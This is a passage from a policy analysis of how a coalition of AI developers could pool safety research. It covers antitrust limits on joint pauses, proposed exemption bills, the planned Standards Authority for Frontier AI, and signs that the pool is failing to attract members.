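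AI insurers also have no record of past catastrophes on which to base premiums, and one country's law would not bind developers that do no business there. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article.

### What antitrust law allows

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need an antitrust exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent.

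Lehane is probably right about joint research. Felstead thinks competitors can test one another's models, share reports of safety incidents and build models for safety testing without serious antitrust problems. A court would probably apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees this treatment to companies that carry out joint research under a contract. If they also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act covers ventures run on a "protected and proprietary basis", so a pool doesn't have to publish its results to qualify.

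Antitrust law is much less favorable to some of the obligations that members would accept in return for the research. The 1993 Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. Felstead sees a considerable risk in a contract that requires developers to pause when a model fails a safety test. The risk may be somewhat lower if an independent auditor applies objective tests and tells each developer when to pause. A company doesn't violate antitrust law if it pauses entirely by its own choice, since it has made no agreement, or if the law requires it to pause.

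Members of a coalition therefore can't assume that a good safety reason will protect an agreed delay under antitrust law. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) questioned whether courts may weigh safety against harm to competition. The expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that the National Society of Professional Engineers lost after defending its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. A research pool should be able to show benefits for competition, such as cheaper research and better products.

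Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A coalition can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it is likely to respond to a planned venture. The letter would not stop a rival or customer from suing. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

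Companies have nevertheless asked for an exemption, mainly so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. States may offer another way. In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that a state can authorise companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state would have to adopt a clear policy and actively supervise the companies.

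Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a federal antitrust exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information, software, data and staff to deal with serious AI security risks. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in September, Claims Journal said any such proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026.

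Three of the bill's conditions would matter to a research pool:

- No more than an insubstantial part of an exchange may serve any purpose other than security. A method that also improves products, which is what a holdout is most likely to want, might not qualify.
- Companies that receive information need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. This would be difficult for a small developer whose engineers work on both safety and capabilities.
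- The exemption for exchanging information doesn't permit boycotts. A coalition that shut out a willing competitor might therefore lose its protection.

The government could also seek a court order against an exempt arrangement that was likely to increase the security risks overall. Someone might make that argument against a pool that withheld an important safety method from outsiders.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

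Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its reported tasks do not include pooled research. The fullest public list of them is in 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would work on testing, incident reports and auditors, and would spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises.

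The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members of SAFA's working group thought the center lacked the resources to do enough. If SAFA ran tests that the government didn't, it could provide one of the services in the third design.

The membership terms were also undecided. SAFA would set the criteria for which models need assessment, and the planners did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Those companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. According to 李, some people in the industry feared SAFA would become a barrier to new competitors, particularly open-model developers with little say over the standards.

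Meta would be difficult to recruit. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. Yet five days after The Information's report, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). SAFA could attract these companies if its accredited auditors made the accord's independent audits cheaper or more credible.

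That attraction would be weak if any company could hire the same auditors without joining. It would also depend on what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. Stan reported that SAFA's enforcement powers had not yet been set out.

### Signs that the research is not attracting members

Before it launches, a coalition should decide what would count as failure, because its founders will be tempted to explain away bad results. The table lists some signs of failure.

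| Sign | What to record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use results sooner than planned | When each result is finished and when an outsider first uses it | The early leaks may be of minor results |
| Eligible companies use the published research but don't apply | Their use of it, and their reasons for staying out | Legal or political obstacles |
| Applicants ask for lighter obligations but not for more research | The requests that each side makes | The obligations may be badly designed |
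| New members already met most of the obligations | Their safety practices in the year before joining | They may have been preparing to join |
| Members keep their best safety work out of the pool | Safety work that they later publish or announce alone | It may reveal commercial secrets |
| The coalition keeps weakening its rules to win signatures | The tests and delays that it requires each year | Experience may have shown that some rules were useless |

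No single sign would be conclusive, but the first, how long results take to reach outsiders, is easy to compare with a target. In the base example, a pool that relies on secrecy has to keep its results from outsiders for about 10 months. If holdouts regularly get them in four months, the coalition should publish more and spend the money on services.

The coalition can also test the offer directly by selling a holdout a few months' access to one research programme, with no obligations attached. If the holdout won't pay even a small fee, it is unlikely to accept $50 million of obligations for the same research. If it pays, the coalition learns roughly what the research is worth to it, though the holdout may bargain for a low price.

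A growing open alternative would be another warning sign for the pool. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others had launched the Open Secure AI Alliance and pledged to build and share open tools. It passed 120 members within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Any developer can use open tools without joining the alliance, so they reduce what a members-only pool can add. The alliance's growth also suggests that companies will join a safety group that offers no exclusive research, at least when they don't have to delay their products to join.

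A pool may be worth running for its members even if it attracts no holdouts. Suppose eight developers each spend $6 million a year testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, for a total of $48 million. If they pooled the work, two independent teams could each develop a set of tests for $6 million, and running both sets might cost each developer $1 million. The total would be $20 million, and each developer would have a second set of results to compare with the first.

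Results from common tests would also be easier to compare than results from the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. If one team ran the same tests on every model under the same conditions, customers and regulators could see more clearly which models were safer. The pool could publish the general method but keep the questions secret, so outsiders could build similar tests without spoiling the originals.
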